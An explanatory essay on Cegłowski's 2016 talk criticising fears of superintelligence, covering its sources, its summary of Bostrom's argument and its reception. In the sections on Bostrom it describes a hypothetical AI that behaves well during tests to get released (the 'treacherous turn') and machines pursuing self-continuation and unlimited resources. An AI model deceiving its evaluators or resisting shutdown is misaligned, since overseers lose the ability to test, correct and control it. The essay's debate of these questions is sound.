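# Maciej Cegłowski's 2016 talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People": origins and reception

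## How the Zagreb keynote came about

"Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People" is a talk by Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist who ran the bookmarking site Pinboard. He gave it on 29 October 2016 as a keynote at WebCamp Zagreb, a Croatian conference for software developers and designers. The video is 45 minutes long. Cegłowski also published a written version, *Superintelligence* (2016), on Idle Words, his site for essays and talks. The talk was about the belief that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity. He thought the arguments for this belief were poor, and that it harmed both the people who held it and the industry in which many of them were powerful.

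A superintelligence would be a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The usual account of how one might arise starts with a program that is as good as its makers at designing AI. Such a program could redesign itself to be more capable, then use the added capability to redesign itself again, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. Electronic hardware works much faster than neurons, so many rounds might fit into days or hours. The runaway growth in capability that could follow is called an intelligence explosion. If the resulting machine had goals its makers never intended, they might have no way to stop it.

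The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this reasoning in his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (Oxford University Press, 2014). In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, published in the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) reviewed the book as a study of the future of AI and the risks it may pose to human civilization. In Zagreb, Cegłowski misdated the book by a year and described it as a synthesis of what he called the alarmist view of AI.

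By 2016 that view had well-known adherents. Cegłowski named the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and "a whole raft of Silicon Valley investors and billionaires". Musk had compared work on AI to summoning a demon and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Cegłowski quoted these remarks in the text of an earlier talk, *Web Design* (2014), on Idle Words.

Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, made the case at more length in two 2015 blog posts. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He argued that the machine would not have to be malicious to be a threat, because most goals could make use of resources that people currently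 use. Altman declined to say whether the danger was ten years away or a hundred, because software that improves itself might seem to progress slowly and then "all of a sudden go vertical". He recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

### Cegłowski's earlier talks

Cegłowski came to the subject as a critic of the technology industry. He ran Pinboard, a small business that he described as an archive for about twenty thousand people, and most of his conference talks in 2015 and 2016 were about how much larger companies used the data they gathered. But he had also been criticizing the fear of AI since at least September 2014, when he spoke at a design conference in Washington.

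In the Washington talk Cegłowski described three visions of what the web is for: connecting people and knowledge, fixing the world with software, and becoming immortal through neural implants, sentient computers and the Singularity. The Singularity is the moment at which progress becomes so fast that all present problems vanish. He called the third vision insane and blamed it on bad science fiction that powerful people had read as children. His examples were Musk and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a Google employee who, Cegłowski said, sincerely believed he would never die. In Zagreb he brought up Kurzweil and the immortality joke again. He also repeated his complaint about science fiction, but this time he wanted programmers to read Stanisław Lem and the Strugatsky brothers, who wrote under communism and in his view understood the limits of utopian thinking.

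In 2014, Cegłowski's case against the fear itself was thin. He pointed out that the most advanced brain simulation was of a nematode worm with 302 neurons, and even that was imperfect. He said that serious AI researchers would describe progress as slow and linear, and that the people most afraid of AI had the least experience with it. He was more careful in Zagreb, where he granted that machine intelligence would change the world profoundly, laid out six premises behind Bostrom's argument before attacking it, and described many believers as "freakishly smart". He no longer attributed the fear to ignorance, and instead asked why clever people found the idea so persuasive.

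Cegłowski's talks in autumn 2015 supplied a different part of the material. *What Happens Next Will Amaze You* (2015), from September, was about personal data and the people who collect it. On 1 October, in *Haunted By Data* (2015), on Idle Words, he told a big-data conference in New York that personal data resembled nuclear waste because it stays dangerous for longer than the companies guarding it survive. He asked the audience to collect less data, store less of it, and never keep it forever, and he proposed a law limiting the collection of behavioural data to 90 days. In the trade press, BigDATAwire's *Big Data Really Freaks This Guy Out* (2015) reported the speech at length, including its warning that the industry was heading for its own Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979. DSHR's Blog (2015) called the speech a must-read and compared data leaks to nuclear ones.

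The Zagreb talk also opens with nuclear physics, describing how scientists in 1945 worked out whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The more important link is Cegłowski's argument about data. He observed that the AI successes of the day came from feeding enormous amounts of data to fairly simple neural networks. Anyone who thinks this approach will lead to true machine intelligence therefore has a reason to want as much raw data, and so as much surveillance, as possible. Cegłowski had spent a year telling companies to stop hoarding data, and he saw the belief in superintelligence as an excuse for the practice he most disliked.

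He had already put the two together in June 2016, four months before Zagreb, on a panel at a social science conference in Berkeley. Another panellist was Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who took the danger seriously. In a ten-minute talk, published on Idle Words as *The Moral Economy of Tech* (2016), Cegłowski argued that programmers are used to systems that other people designed and that can always be understood through analysis, and wrongly expect the rest of the world to work the same way. He saw anxiety about superintelligence, and Musk's belief that we live in a computer simulation, as the dark side of this fantasy of control: "Instead of writing the software, you are the software." He called both fake problems and contrasted them with the real one that technologists had created, a surveillance apparatus that a future government could use against a despised minority.

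Cegłowski's Berkeley talk contained much of the Zagreb talk's social criticism in short form. In Berkeley he pointed to poverty in Oakland, next door to the technology boom, and said that earlier attempts at a rationalist utopia had failed. In Zagreb he cited California's poverty rate and compared the promise to save all future humanity with the promises of communists, who had also asked people to put up with present misery until the world was fixed.

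A fourth talk, *Deep-Fried Data* (2016), published on Idle Words, was given at the Library of Congress on 27 September, a month before Zagreb. It covered machine learning as librarians might encounter it. Cegłowski compared the technique to a deep fryer, which makes anything taste good, and told his listeners to ask what their data was being fried in. He warned that a system trained on unexamined data picks up the prejudices in it, which he called money laundering for bias. He ended the Zagreb talk with a related concern, saying that the pressing ethical questions are about how people exploit one another with these systems or carelessly build immoral behaviour into them.

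Cegłowski added references to Bostrom in the Zagreb keynote. Bostrom's name doesn't appear in the texts of the Washington, New York, Berkeley or Library of Congress talks, where Cegłowski dismissed the fear of AI in a few paragraphs, if he mentioned it at all.

### Sydney, two weeks later

On 11 November Cegłowski gave the closing keynote, *Who Will Command The Robot Armies?* (2016, on Idle Words), at Direction, a conference in Sydney. The organisers had reason to invite him back, since people had watched the video of his 2015 talk there, "The Website Obesity Crisis", hundreds of thousands of times, according to Web Directions' *Maciej Cegłowski video from Direction 16* (2016). In the new talk he considered the candidates for command one by one, including the military, the police, Google, Amazon and careless programmers on a deadline, but did not describe a machine uprising. He concluded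 that the armies would go to whoever wanted them most, because everybody wanted control without responsibility.

The Zagreb and Sydney talks share several details. In both, Cegłowski called Google Home, a speaker with an always-on microphone that Google was then bringing to market, "Orwellian". He remarked in Zagreb that programmers "can't even build a secure webcam", and in Sydney he described a recent attack in which webcams with fixed passwords had helped to knock large websites offline. Near the end of the Berkeley, Zagreb and Sydney talks, he said that the industry had built a powerful instrument of social control. He added in Berkeley that its builders had left a loaded gun lying around, in Zagreb that the people in charge of it were "distracted by a crazy idea", and in Sydney that they had never had a plan. Superintelligence, the main subject of the Zagreb talk, appears in Sydney only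 in a passing joke about sentient machines that will somehow help us create a model society.

Cegłowski told his Sydney audience that John Allsopp had invited him and that he had proposed to speak on accountability in automated systems. Allsopp, he said, had explained that the conference needed people to turn up, which was why the talk featured robots. No comparable account exists for Zagreb. Cegłowski did not explain in the text of that talk who had invited him or why he chose this subject for this audience, and the conference programme lists only his name, title and time.

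### The place on the programme

Cegłowski's subject was far from the rest of the programme. WebCamp Zagreb (2016) listed 28 talks over two days, and no title but his refers to artificial intelligence. Friday's talks included ones on React, scaling MySQL databases and what goes wrong with JavaScript. Cegłowski opened the second day, a Saturday, at ten in the morning, with nothing scheduled against him. The sessions that followed dealt with event-driven services, mistakes in deploying software, the Dart programming language and using the SQLite database for offline maps.

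The keynote was not the only talk without code. Friday had opened with "The Code Manifesto: Empowering our community", and a Saturday afternoon session covered how to flourish in an age of digital distraction. The organisers evidently liked to start each day with something broader than a tool. Even so, a long attack on a work of philosophy was an odd choice. *how to tame your superintelligent robot…* (Weird Things, 2017) made the same point a few months later, noting that keynote speakers at such events usually promote a new tool or approach. The post supposed that Cegłowski had noticed technology celebrities warning about AI and decided to rebuke them. That fits his earlier talks, but it is a reader's reconstruction.

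### October's news in the talk

Cegłowski drew several passages from that month's press. Under the heading "Megalomania" he quoted Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, who had told President Obama that a "predominantly male gang of kids, mostly white" was building the core of AI, and that many of them hoped machines would spare them the mess of politics. Ito made the remark in a White House conversation that *Wired* arranged for an issue guest-edited by Obama. According to MIT News, the magazine published the conversation online on 12 October, 17 days before the talk.

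Another source was Tad Friend's profile of Altman in the *New Yorker* of 10 October. It was widely read in the industry. Lashinsky (2016), in *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*, called it remarkable and admitted spending two weeks on it, and SFist (2016) led its summary with Altman's expectation of an apocalypse caused by AI. Friend wrote that two technology billionaires had secretly engaged scientists to break humanity out of the simulation. Business Insider quoted the passage in *Tech billionaires are asking scientists for help breaking humans out of the computer simulation*. Cegłowski instead spoke of at least one American plutocrat, "almost certainly Elon Musk", who had hired a pair of coders. Musk's name was Cegłowski's guess, since Friend did not identify either billionaire.

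In the Zagreb talk, Cegłowski used Altman as his main example of what he called AI cosplay, the habit of behaving as one imagines a superintelligent machine would. As evidence, he said that Altman had assigned teams to reinvent cities and was doing secret political work to swing the coming election. He gave no source for either claim. Friend's profile, published three weeks before the talk, is a plausible source for both, but the connection is unproven.

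### When the text appeared

The Idle Words page gives the date of the talk and links to the video, but has no posting date. The text was online by 23 December 2016, when the widely read blog Boing Boing (2016) recommended the talk during the late-December surge of attention. The text was therefore posted within eight weeks of the talk.

Cegłowski's other talks of the year reached readers sooner. He spoke in Berkeley on 26 June, and two days later Healy (2016), in *SASE Panel on The Moral Economy of Technology*, recommended the published remarks. Boing Boing (2016) discussed the Library of Congress talk within six days. The Sydney text was out within three weeks, since it appears among Data & Society's bookmarks for *Who Will Command The Robot Armies?* (2016) on 2 December. A Zagreb text posted in early November would probably have drawn some notice before Christmas, so Cegłowski may well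 have published it late, and after the Sydney one, but the date remains uncertain.

The text is not a transcript either. Cegłowski added a bracketed note, which nobody in the hall would have needed, to explain which Apple event he meant by "last night". The surviving transcript of his Sydney talk, *Who Will Command The Robot Armies?*, gives an idea of how freely he revised. He said on stage that a portable air purifier weighed 40 kilograms, but the published text gives its weight as eight.

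## How the talk presents Bostrom's book

Cegłowski opened with physicists' past fear that an atomic explosion could start a runaway reaction in the air. The fireball would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history, perhaps hot enough to fuse nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei can combine into magnesium and an alpha particle, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts, and if that energy caused further fusions, the atmosphere would burn. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski said they could trust the result because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. He then turned to a second possible runaway reaction, in which a machine surpasses human intelligence very quickly.

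Cegłowski placed the episode in 1945. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, dates the worry to 1942 and attributes it to Robert Oppenheimer. The profile also shows that Bostrom treats the same story as the first scientific analysis of a threat to humanity's existence, and as a precedent for studying strange catastrophes before they can happen. Cegłowski also called the physicists' concern legitimate, but he stressed that they had a good theory to calculate with. If he was right, a calculation can settle this kind of fear only where the underlying science is sound.

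### The six premises

Cegłowski next listed what he thought a person must believe for Bostrom's argument to work:

1. Thinking minds exist, so intelligence is possible in principle.
2. The brain is an ordinary, though extraordinarily complicated, arrangement of matter. With enough knowledge, people could reproduce its behaviour in electronics. Cegłowski noted that the physicist Roger Penrose, who suspects quantum effects in the brain, would disagree, as would people who think a brain needs a soul.
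3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Cegłowski compared this to speed: evolution produced the cheetah, but it had to produce human beings before there could be a motorcycle.
4. Computers can still become smaller and faster by several orders of magnitude.
5. An AI would work at the speed of electronics. It could also move into a redesigned version of itself without spending years relearning everything.
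6. Whatever its goals, an AI would want to improve itself.

As Cegłowski presents Bostrom's argument, a machine as intelligent as a person is possible if minds exist and brains are ordinary matter. A much more intelligent machine is also possible if human intelligence is not the upper limit and hardware can still improve. The machine would want to improve itself, and its electronic speed would let it do so quickly. The result would be an intelligence explosion that stops only at some natural limit.

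Even if all six premises are true, they establish only that such a machine could become extremely capable very quickly, not that anyone will build it or that it would hurt people. Cegłowski announced "disaster" at the end of the list, but that conclusion depends on a claim he made later and did not number, that an AI's values would not resemble human ones unless its designers tuned them with great care. He called such machines "evil by default" and compared them to a plant on an alien planet, which would probably be poisonous.

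Bostrom put the most emphasis on what a superintelligence might do once it existed. The philosopher John Danaher reconstructed the book's central argument on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), and found three theses in it. One is that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Another, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The last, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as gaining resources. Human bodies consist of useful matter, and people need other resources to live. The first superintelligence could therefore have both the power and a reason to do things that would kill everyone. Cegłowski's six premises are mainly about how a superintelligence might arise, which Bostrom covers before this argument.

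### The joke-telling robot

To illustrate runaway self-improvement, Cegłowski described a team building a robot to say funny things. Every day the programmers redesign the software, compile it and listen to a joke. The early jokes are feeble ("What's grey and can't swim? A castle."). As the robot improves, it develops good instincts about humour, and the designers begin to take its advice. While they are home for a weekend, the robot recompiles itself repeatedly, each time optimizing the part of itself that is good at optimizing. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any person who ever lived, and the researchers die laughing at its greeting, as does everyone else who communicates with it. A few manage to beg it to stop, and the robot explains that it doesn't care whether people live, because its goal is just to be funny. It then builds spaceships to find other species to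 amuse.

Cegłowski openly called this a caricature, meant to "vaccinate" the audience against Bostrom's argument. He then gave the standard example, the paperclip maximizer, a machine that runs a paperclip factory and ends up turning people into paperclips. Listeners who have just laughed at the robot will find this example harder to take seriously.

The story preserves several of Bostrom's ideas, including the loop of self-improvement, the highly intelligent machine with a trivial goal, and the machine's indifference to human life. But the robot's victims die from its product, whereas in Bostrom's argument people die because the machine has another use for the resources they need, so a goal can be dangerous without being deadly in itself.

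Cegłowski also left out the obvious precaution of testing. In his robot story, researchers leave a self-modifying program alone for two days. Bostrom agreed that it would be "incredible" for a project to release such a dangerous machine, and he considered the objection that careful tests in a closed environment would reveal the danger. He answered that an unfriendly AI, if intelligent enough, would behave well during the tests in order to be released, and he called its later change of behaviour a treacherous turn. Danaher, on Philosophical Disquisitions, found this plausible but troubling, since it seems to mean that no amount of evidence could show an AI to be safe. That is a more serious problem for Bostrom than the robot story, which can make his conclusion sound absurd but has no bearing on how likely it is.

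### What Bostrom wrote

In the text on Idle Words, Cegłowski summarised the book as a case that an intelligence explosion is "both dangerous and inevitable given a set of modest assumptions". His mistake about the publication date doesn't affect the argument, but the word "inevitable" matters because Bostrom hedged his claims. In the passage that Danaher quoted, Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence "may" have the power to shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike human ones, and "would likely" have reasons to seek resources without limit. Bostrom expected the result to be either very good or catastrophic, according to the Oxford Martin School, but thought that people could still secure the good outcome because they make the first move. He also wrote that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and said in an endnote that he didn't know which.

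The AI developer Ben Goertzel, who knew Bostrom and had followed his work for years, had a similar impression of the book. In a long review, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), he reported that no sentence in the book states outright that ordinary AI research would probably end in human extinction, but he heard that message as an undertone through much of it. One chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and Goertzel complained that Bostrom kept sliding from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification. "Inevitable" is therefore wrong as a report of Bostrom's words, but it exaggerates an impression that Goertzel shared.

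The other discrepancy is in the premise about self-improvement. Cegłowski said that whatever goals an AI had, "it's going to want to improve itself", and two sentences later that it would "find it useful" to do so. Bostrom made only the second claim, with qualifications.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defined instrumental convergence in terms he repeated almost unchanged in the book. Some intermediate aims would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine built to calculate the digits of pi and one built to count the grains of sand on a beach need no love of life or power to pursue such aims. Each will get further if nobody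 switches it off, and each can use more computing power. Even a machine that had to make only 32 paperclips might keep taking resources to check its count, if it had no better use for them.

Bostrom did not think that every agent would seek more intelligence. One with access to reliable expert advice might have little use for it, and one that needed a lot of resources to think might prefer to have less. He gave the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He expected intelligence to be extremely valuable in a special case, where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. He also avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, whereas people can pursue a goal without one, as most do when they file a tax return.

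Cegłowski later gave the example of a brilliant roommate who lacked ambition and played video games all day. Such an example makes it easy to attack a claim about what AIs want, but does little against a claim about what would be useful to them. To answer the claim about usefulness, a critic has to show that the machines people actually build would have goals for which more intelligence or resources would not help, or would not be worth acquiring. Goertzel took this approach. He wrote that nobody knows whether Bostrom's "wide range" covers 90 per cent of possible minds or a hundredth of one per cent, and that people will in any case build and teach an AI rather than pick one at random from all possible minds. If he was right, instrumental convergence could be true and still have little bearing on real machines.

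Cegłowski was also unfair to a proposal for giving machines good values. He read out the definition of "coherent extrapolated volition" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, which begins with what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", and then told the audience to go and write the code. The passage is a poor specification, but Bostrom discussed the idea because he doubted that people could write a good one, as the investor Ian Hogarth explained in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*. Human moral beliefs may contain grave errors, so under the proposal the machine would work out what people would want if they were wiser. It is fair to ask whether anyone could build that, but Cegłowski joked about it without giving an argument.

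### The visitors in robes

Between the premises and his objections, Cegłowski explained why he distrusted such arguments even when he could not refute them. In his twenties he lived in Vermont and listened to Art Bell, a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists, on late drives home through the forest. He would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Stories about superintelligence gave him the same feeling.

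He then asked his listeners to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. Taking the inside view means asking the visitors how they know and why the UFO is coming, and judging the claim by their arguments. In his example, their case seems irrefutable after an hour. Taking the outside view means considering what kind of claim it is and who is making it. The visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so they are probably a cult, however good their argument is.

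Cegłowski supported his argument with *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Other eccentric historians were almost as persuasive, but their theories contradicted one another, so Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge such arguments and stopped trying.

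He justified this with Bayes' rule. Hearing a convincing argument should multiply the odds of its conclusion by how often true claims come with arguments that convincing, divided by how often false claims do. If true claims come with a convincing argument 90 per cent of the time and false ones 30 per cent, the odds triple. If a listener finds arguments for true and false claims convincing equally often, the odds don't change. The policy of ignoring arguments is therefore right only for someone who can't tell good ones from bad.

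Cegłowski described Alexander as "simply somebody who could not trust his judgement", but Alexander's claim in the essay was narrower. He called himself gullible about ancient history, where he deferred to professors of archaeology, and said he still trusted his own reason in most other cases. He was also glad that some people never learn this helplessness, because only they can discover that a basic belief is wrong. He kept all these points in a later version, Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*.

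Other parts of Alexander's essay would have helped Cegłowski more than the part he used. Alexander suggested that very clever people may be easier to recruit to extreme causes because nobody has ever argued them into something foolish, so they haven't learned caution. He also praised intelligent friends for not living by certain arguments they couldn't refute, including one of Bostrom's about whether we live in a computer simulation. Alexander's advice to defer to experts would also have favoured Cegłowski at the time, since Khatchadourian had reported in 2015 that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction.

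Cegłowski's own opening example shows the weakness of the outside view. To an outsider, scientists in a remote compound who worry about setting fire to the sky would look a lot like the visitors in robes, and people had to check the physics to tell the difference. If the outside view is sound, it gives a listener reason to start with low odds and demand strong evidence, but it cannot show that the claim is false.

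### The case from the outside

After objecting to the arguments themselves, Cegłowski asked, "What kind of person does sincerely believing this stuff turn you into?" His answer gave reasons to doubt the belief and also criticized its effects, which could be bad even if the belief were true.

Cegłowski began by saying that "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities" were the hallmark of AI alarmism, his name for the belief that superintelligent AI threatens humanity. As an example, he read out a passage in which Bostrom represents the happiness of each future life as a teardrop of joy and says the tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. He quoted the passage accurately, but it contains no tiny probability. *Nick Bostrom: How big is the cosmic endowment?*, a forum post, shows that in the book the passage concludes an estimate of how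 many people could ever live. Bostrom imagines probes travelling at half the speed of light, structures that capture most of a star's energy, and computers that run human minds. Assuming that no aliens have claimed the space, he estimates that at least 10^58 lives are possible.

Bostrom has done the multiplication elsewhere, however. By Khatchadourian's account, he reasoned that if a vast digital civilization has even a one per cent chance of coming about, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth far more than a billion present lives. The book's figure of 10^58 lives helps explain why this troubled Cegłowski. If a programmer's work has one chance in 10^40 of saving those lives, the expected gain is 10^58 × 10^−40 = 10^18 lives. That is more than a hundred million times the present population of the world, and no work on malaria or poverty could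 match it. If the chance is one in 10^60 instead, the expected gain is a hundredth of one life. The decision depends on which probability is right, and nobody can tell.

This objection, if it succeeds, discredits a way of setting priorities but does not show that the danger is small. A person could worry about the danger without any exotic arithmetic, because a one per cent chance of losing everyone now alive would be an expected loss of about 80 million people, even without counting future lives.

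Cegłowski next argued that belief in superintelligence is a religion for people who think they have none. Rather than start by believing in God, he said, they imagine building an all-powerful, all-knowing machine that will be either benevolent or the Devil. They also see an urgent need to act and to give money. He listed four routes to immortality that the belief offers: medical nanotechnology, copying brains into computers, reconstructing the dead from records and other people's memories, and backups kept by whoever runs our simulated world.

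The technology writer Jaron Lanier had made the same point a year earlier, when he told Khatchadourian that the debate was really about religion. Khatchadourian's profile also lends the comparison some support, since he found a longing for immortality throughout Bostrom's articles. The resemblance may explain why the idea attracts people, and it is a good reason to check their reasoning for wishful thinking. That explanation fits the promise of eternal life better than the prediction that everyone will die, and it doesn't settle whether either is true.

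The rest of Cegłowski's case was about how believers in AI behave. He thought that people who expect a machine to take over the world use the prospect to justify taking it over first, and that this led to what he called "AI cosplay". He listed six abilities from Bostrom's book (intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity) and said that believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be working through the list themselves. He compared them to nine-year-olds in a tent who mistake their own shadows for a monster.

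The six items are Bostrom's, but he called them superpowers and meant something much more extreme. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that an AI has one only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. No investor comes close to that standard. Cegłowski also said that an AI would "have to master" all six, but it would not, because a machine that was good enough at AI research might build the others. Most ambitious founders work on strategy, persuasion and making money, whatever they think of AI. To show that the belief causes the behaviour, Cegłowski would have needed to compare believers with similar people who don't share it, but he relied mainly on the example of Sam Altman.

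Cegłowski's last charge was that believers were distracted from the surveillance their industry had built and from the ways people could use automated systems to exploit one another. He returned to the physicists and imagined them so absorbed in the burning atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons. He also quoted John Rich's warning that cholera will kill a lot of people if everyone is too busy pondering infinity to mend the sewers. This would be a strong reason to change priorities if worry about superintelligence takes attention from present harms. Cegłowski assumed that it does, although the actual physicists managed both to check whether the atmosphere would ignite and to build the bomb.

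### The alchemists

After criticizing other people's beliefs, Cegłowski said he believed that our understanding of the mind is where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. He meant this partly as praise. Many alchemists were diligent experimenters who kept notebooks and asked good questions, and they were right that matter consists of tiny particles. But some products of a reaction escape as gas, and the alchemists' instruments were too crude to show that the products weigh as much as the ingredients. They also followed false clues such as mercury, which fascinated them because it is the only metal that is liquid at room temperature. It isn't very interesting chemically, and it poisoned their brains. Cegłowski compared mercury to thought experiments about superintelligence.

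Cegłowski said that people who study the mind have clues too. Intelligent creatures sleep and dream, people are conscious, children need to play, and some computer programs process images in ways that resemble the brain. But nobody yet knows which of these clues matter. He compared this to an alchemist who might have thought of a rock and a piece of wood as both "substance", with no idea how much more complex the wood was.

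If the comparison with alchemy is right, nobody in 2016 could settle the risk from AI by calculation, as the Los Alamos physicists had settled the risk that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. That counts equally against confident predictions of an intelligence explosion and confident assurances that one won't happen. Cegłowski's own account of the alchemists is hardly reassuring. He said that if someone sent them a modern chemistry textbook, they would look up the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn base metals into gold, and find that we had succeeded. They would also find that the gold is radioactive, and that we use the same knowledge to make a metal of which two handfuls can destroy a city.

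## How the talk spread, 2016 to 2026

The first known attempt to interest other programmers in the talk was a submission in early December 2016 to Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site for programmers. It drew four comments. A second submission later that month drew 580, the largest known discussion of the talk. Y Combinator runs the site, and Sam Altman, Cegłowski's main example of "AI cosplay", led the company at the time. The comment counts come from a list of earlier threads that the site's moderator posted when the talk came up again in 2026.

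The two submissions may have fared differently because the first linked to the 45-minute video of the talk and the second to the written version. The first submission's title began with Cegłowski's name, as the titles of conference recordings often do, while the second used only the title from Idle Words. This would also fit the fact that Cegłowski posted the text late. Luck may also explain the difference, since a link on the site needs some early votes to reach the front page and most links never get them.

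MetaFilter, a community weblog, posted the talk on 22 December, followed by Boing Boing on 23 December, Longform on 31 December and Weird Things on 2 January 2017. There is no evidence that these sites picked it up from one another. Boing Boing credited only Cegłowski and his site, and Weird Things mentioned no other coverage of the talk. Boing Boing had written about Cegłowski before and may have been following his work.

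### What the first outlets made of it

The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow, who wrote the Boing Boing post, needed little persuading. He had co-written a novel called *Rapture of the Nerds* and had argued in an essay that the Singularity was a spiritual belief that could pass for a scientific prediction. He called Bostrom's book a fun read that "palms a lot of cards", but gave no example.

Doctorow was most interested in why the story appeals to comfortable people. People who no longer understand their own field can believe that progress has gone beyond human comprehension, rather than that their time has passed. The privileged can also think of their privilege as a service to humanity, because in the story progress is leading to a better future for everyone.

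Doctorow then gave AI alarmism a meaning that Cegłowski had not. He thought it reflected the worry of a growing class of people whose lives new technology had upended, and also how easily a shrinking, ever richer class dismissed that worry. He wrote that the rich used the story of AI to present this division as natural, inevitable and good. His example was a self-cleaning toilet, which would spare people an unpleasant job, but the cleaners it replaced would get none of the money it saved.

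Cegłowski complained in Zagreb that his rich industry did nothing for the poor people around it, but he didn't discuss people losing their jobs to machines. The believers he named were billionaires, investors and a famous physicist. Doctorow's point about the rich therefore builds on the talk, but he offered no evidence for the assumption behind his point about the have-nots, that people with insecure jobs were the ones afraid of superintelligence.

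Doctorow's extract also changed the emphasis. The long passage he reprinted came entirely from the part of the talk about grandiosity, and included the image of teardrops of joy, the comparison with communism and California's poverty rate. His post included none of Cegłowski's eleven arguments against the idea of superintelligence itself.

Longform's *The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016) was much shorter. Longform recommended long articles from around the web, and it filed the talk under technology as a 30-minute read "on the story we tell ourselves about artificial intelligence". This neutral description did not indicate that Cegłowski thought the story was false.

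The blogger at Weird Things agreed with Cegłowski but was struck by how old the arguments were, having made the same rebuttals in posts and on podcasts since 2008. The blogger also criticized Cegłowski for answering technology celebrities, whose vague worries "might be entirely justified", by attacking the work of Bostrom, who made much more specific claims. This criticism is fair in the case of Musk and Hawking, who may have had reasons to worry other than Bostrom's account of an intelligence explosion. It applies less well to Altman, who had recommended Bostrom's book.

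The blog Weird Things saw the proposal for better science fiction as the new part of the talk. In the blogger's version, realistic stories would teach readers what is possible and warn them to heed the sceptical consensus of AI experts. The post cited the American election of November 2016 as an example of what happens when people follow their instincts and ignore specialists. This turned Cegłowski's suggestion about literature into one about science education. He had recommended Lem and the Strugatsky brothers for a different reason, and his talk did not appeal to a consensus of experts.

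The talk also became part of an argument already under way among researchers. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a critique of Bostrom's book on the website of the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, was posted in May, more than five months before Cegłowski's talk in Zagreb. Readers had responded to it with a critique by Ernest Davis and a reply to Davis by Rob Bensinger, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, had invited the post's author to give a seminar. A later update to the post linked to Cegłowski's talk without comment, which brought the talk to people following the technical dispute.

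*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017), a point-by-point reply to the talk, appeared on 13 January 2017 on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI.

### From 2018 to 2023

The talk returned to Hacker News in November 2018 and drew 248 comments. In 2026 a user called thoughtpeddler, who had just submitted it again, suspected that the 2018 revival was due to BERT, a language model Google had published around then. The same user thought the reason for the talk's next appearance, in January 2023, was obvious, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT only weeks earlier and many people were talking about AI.

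The January 2023 thread drew one comment, though it should have been far busier than the November 2018 thread if AI news was sending programmers back to the talk. News may have prompted someone to submit the link each time, but it doesn't explain how many people commented.

Other readers kept returning to the talk without adding to these figures. In February 2021 the personal blog roblog recommended the Idle Words text, which its writer had "dug out and re-read" repeatedly since 2016. A reader like this may have taken more from the talk than somebody who posted one angry comment, so the counts are a poor guide to its influence. They measure how much people wrote in one place, not whether they agreed with Cegłowski.

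### Hacker News in June 2026

User thoughtpeddler submitted the Idle Words text on 1 June 2026. About six hours later it had 114 points, which are roughly votes in its favour, and people were still commenting two days after that.

Many of the comments had little to do with superintelligence. Cegłowski had imagined a pre-industrial person meeting a cheetah and surviving, and the first commenter on Hacker News replied that there was no record of a cheetah killing an adult human. More than twenty comments followed about fast animals, a Welsh race between runners and horses, and horror stories about slow pursuers. Another long exchange was about *SOMA*, a video game in which an AI keeps humanity alive in forms most people would not want. The earlier totals of 580 and 248 may well include similar digressions.

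Among those who discussed the talk itself, some thought that events had proved Cegłowski right about Altman and his industry. One reader quoted his prediction that the technology elite's secretive behaviour would provoke a backlash, and added, "How right the author was." Another distrusted Altman and Musk because they had compared themselves to Oppenheimer to get attention, then seemed less worried when governments began to discuss regulation. A third pointed to widespread American opposition to data centres. That opposition partly supports the prediction of a backlash, although people can oppose a nearby data centre without having any opinion of Altman. It doesn't confirm Cegłowski's unsourced claim about secret work to swing the 2016 election.

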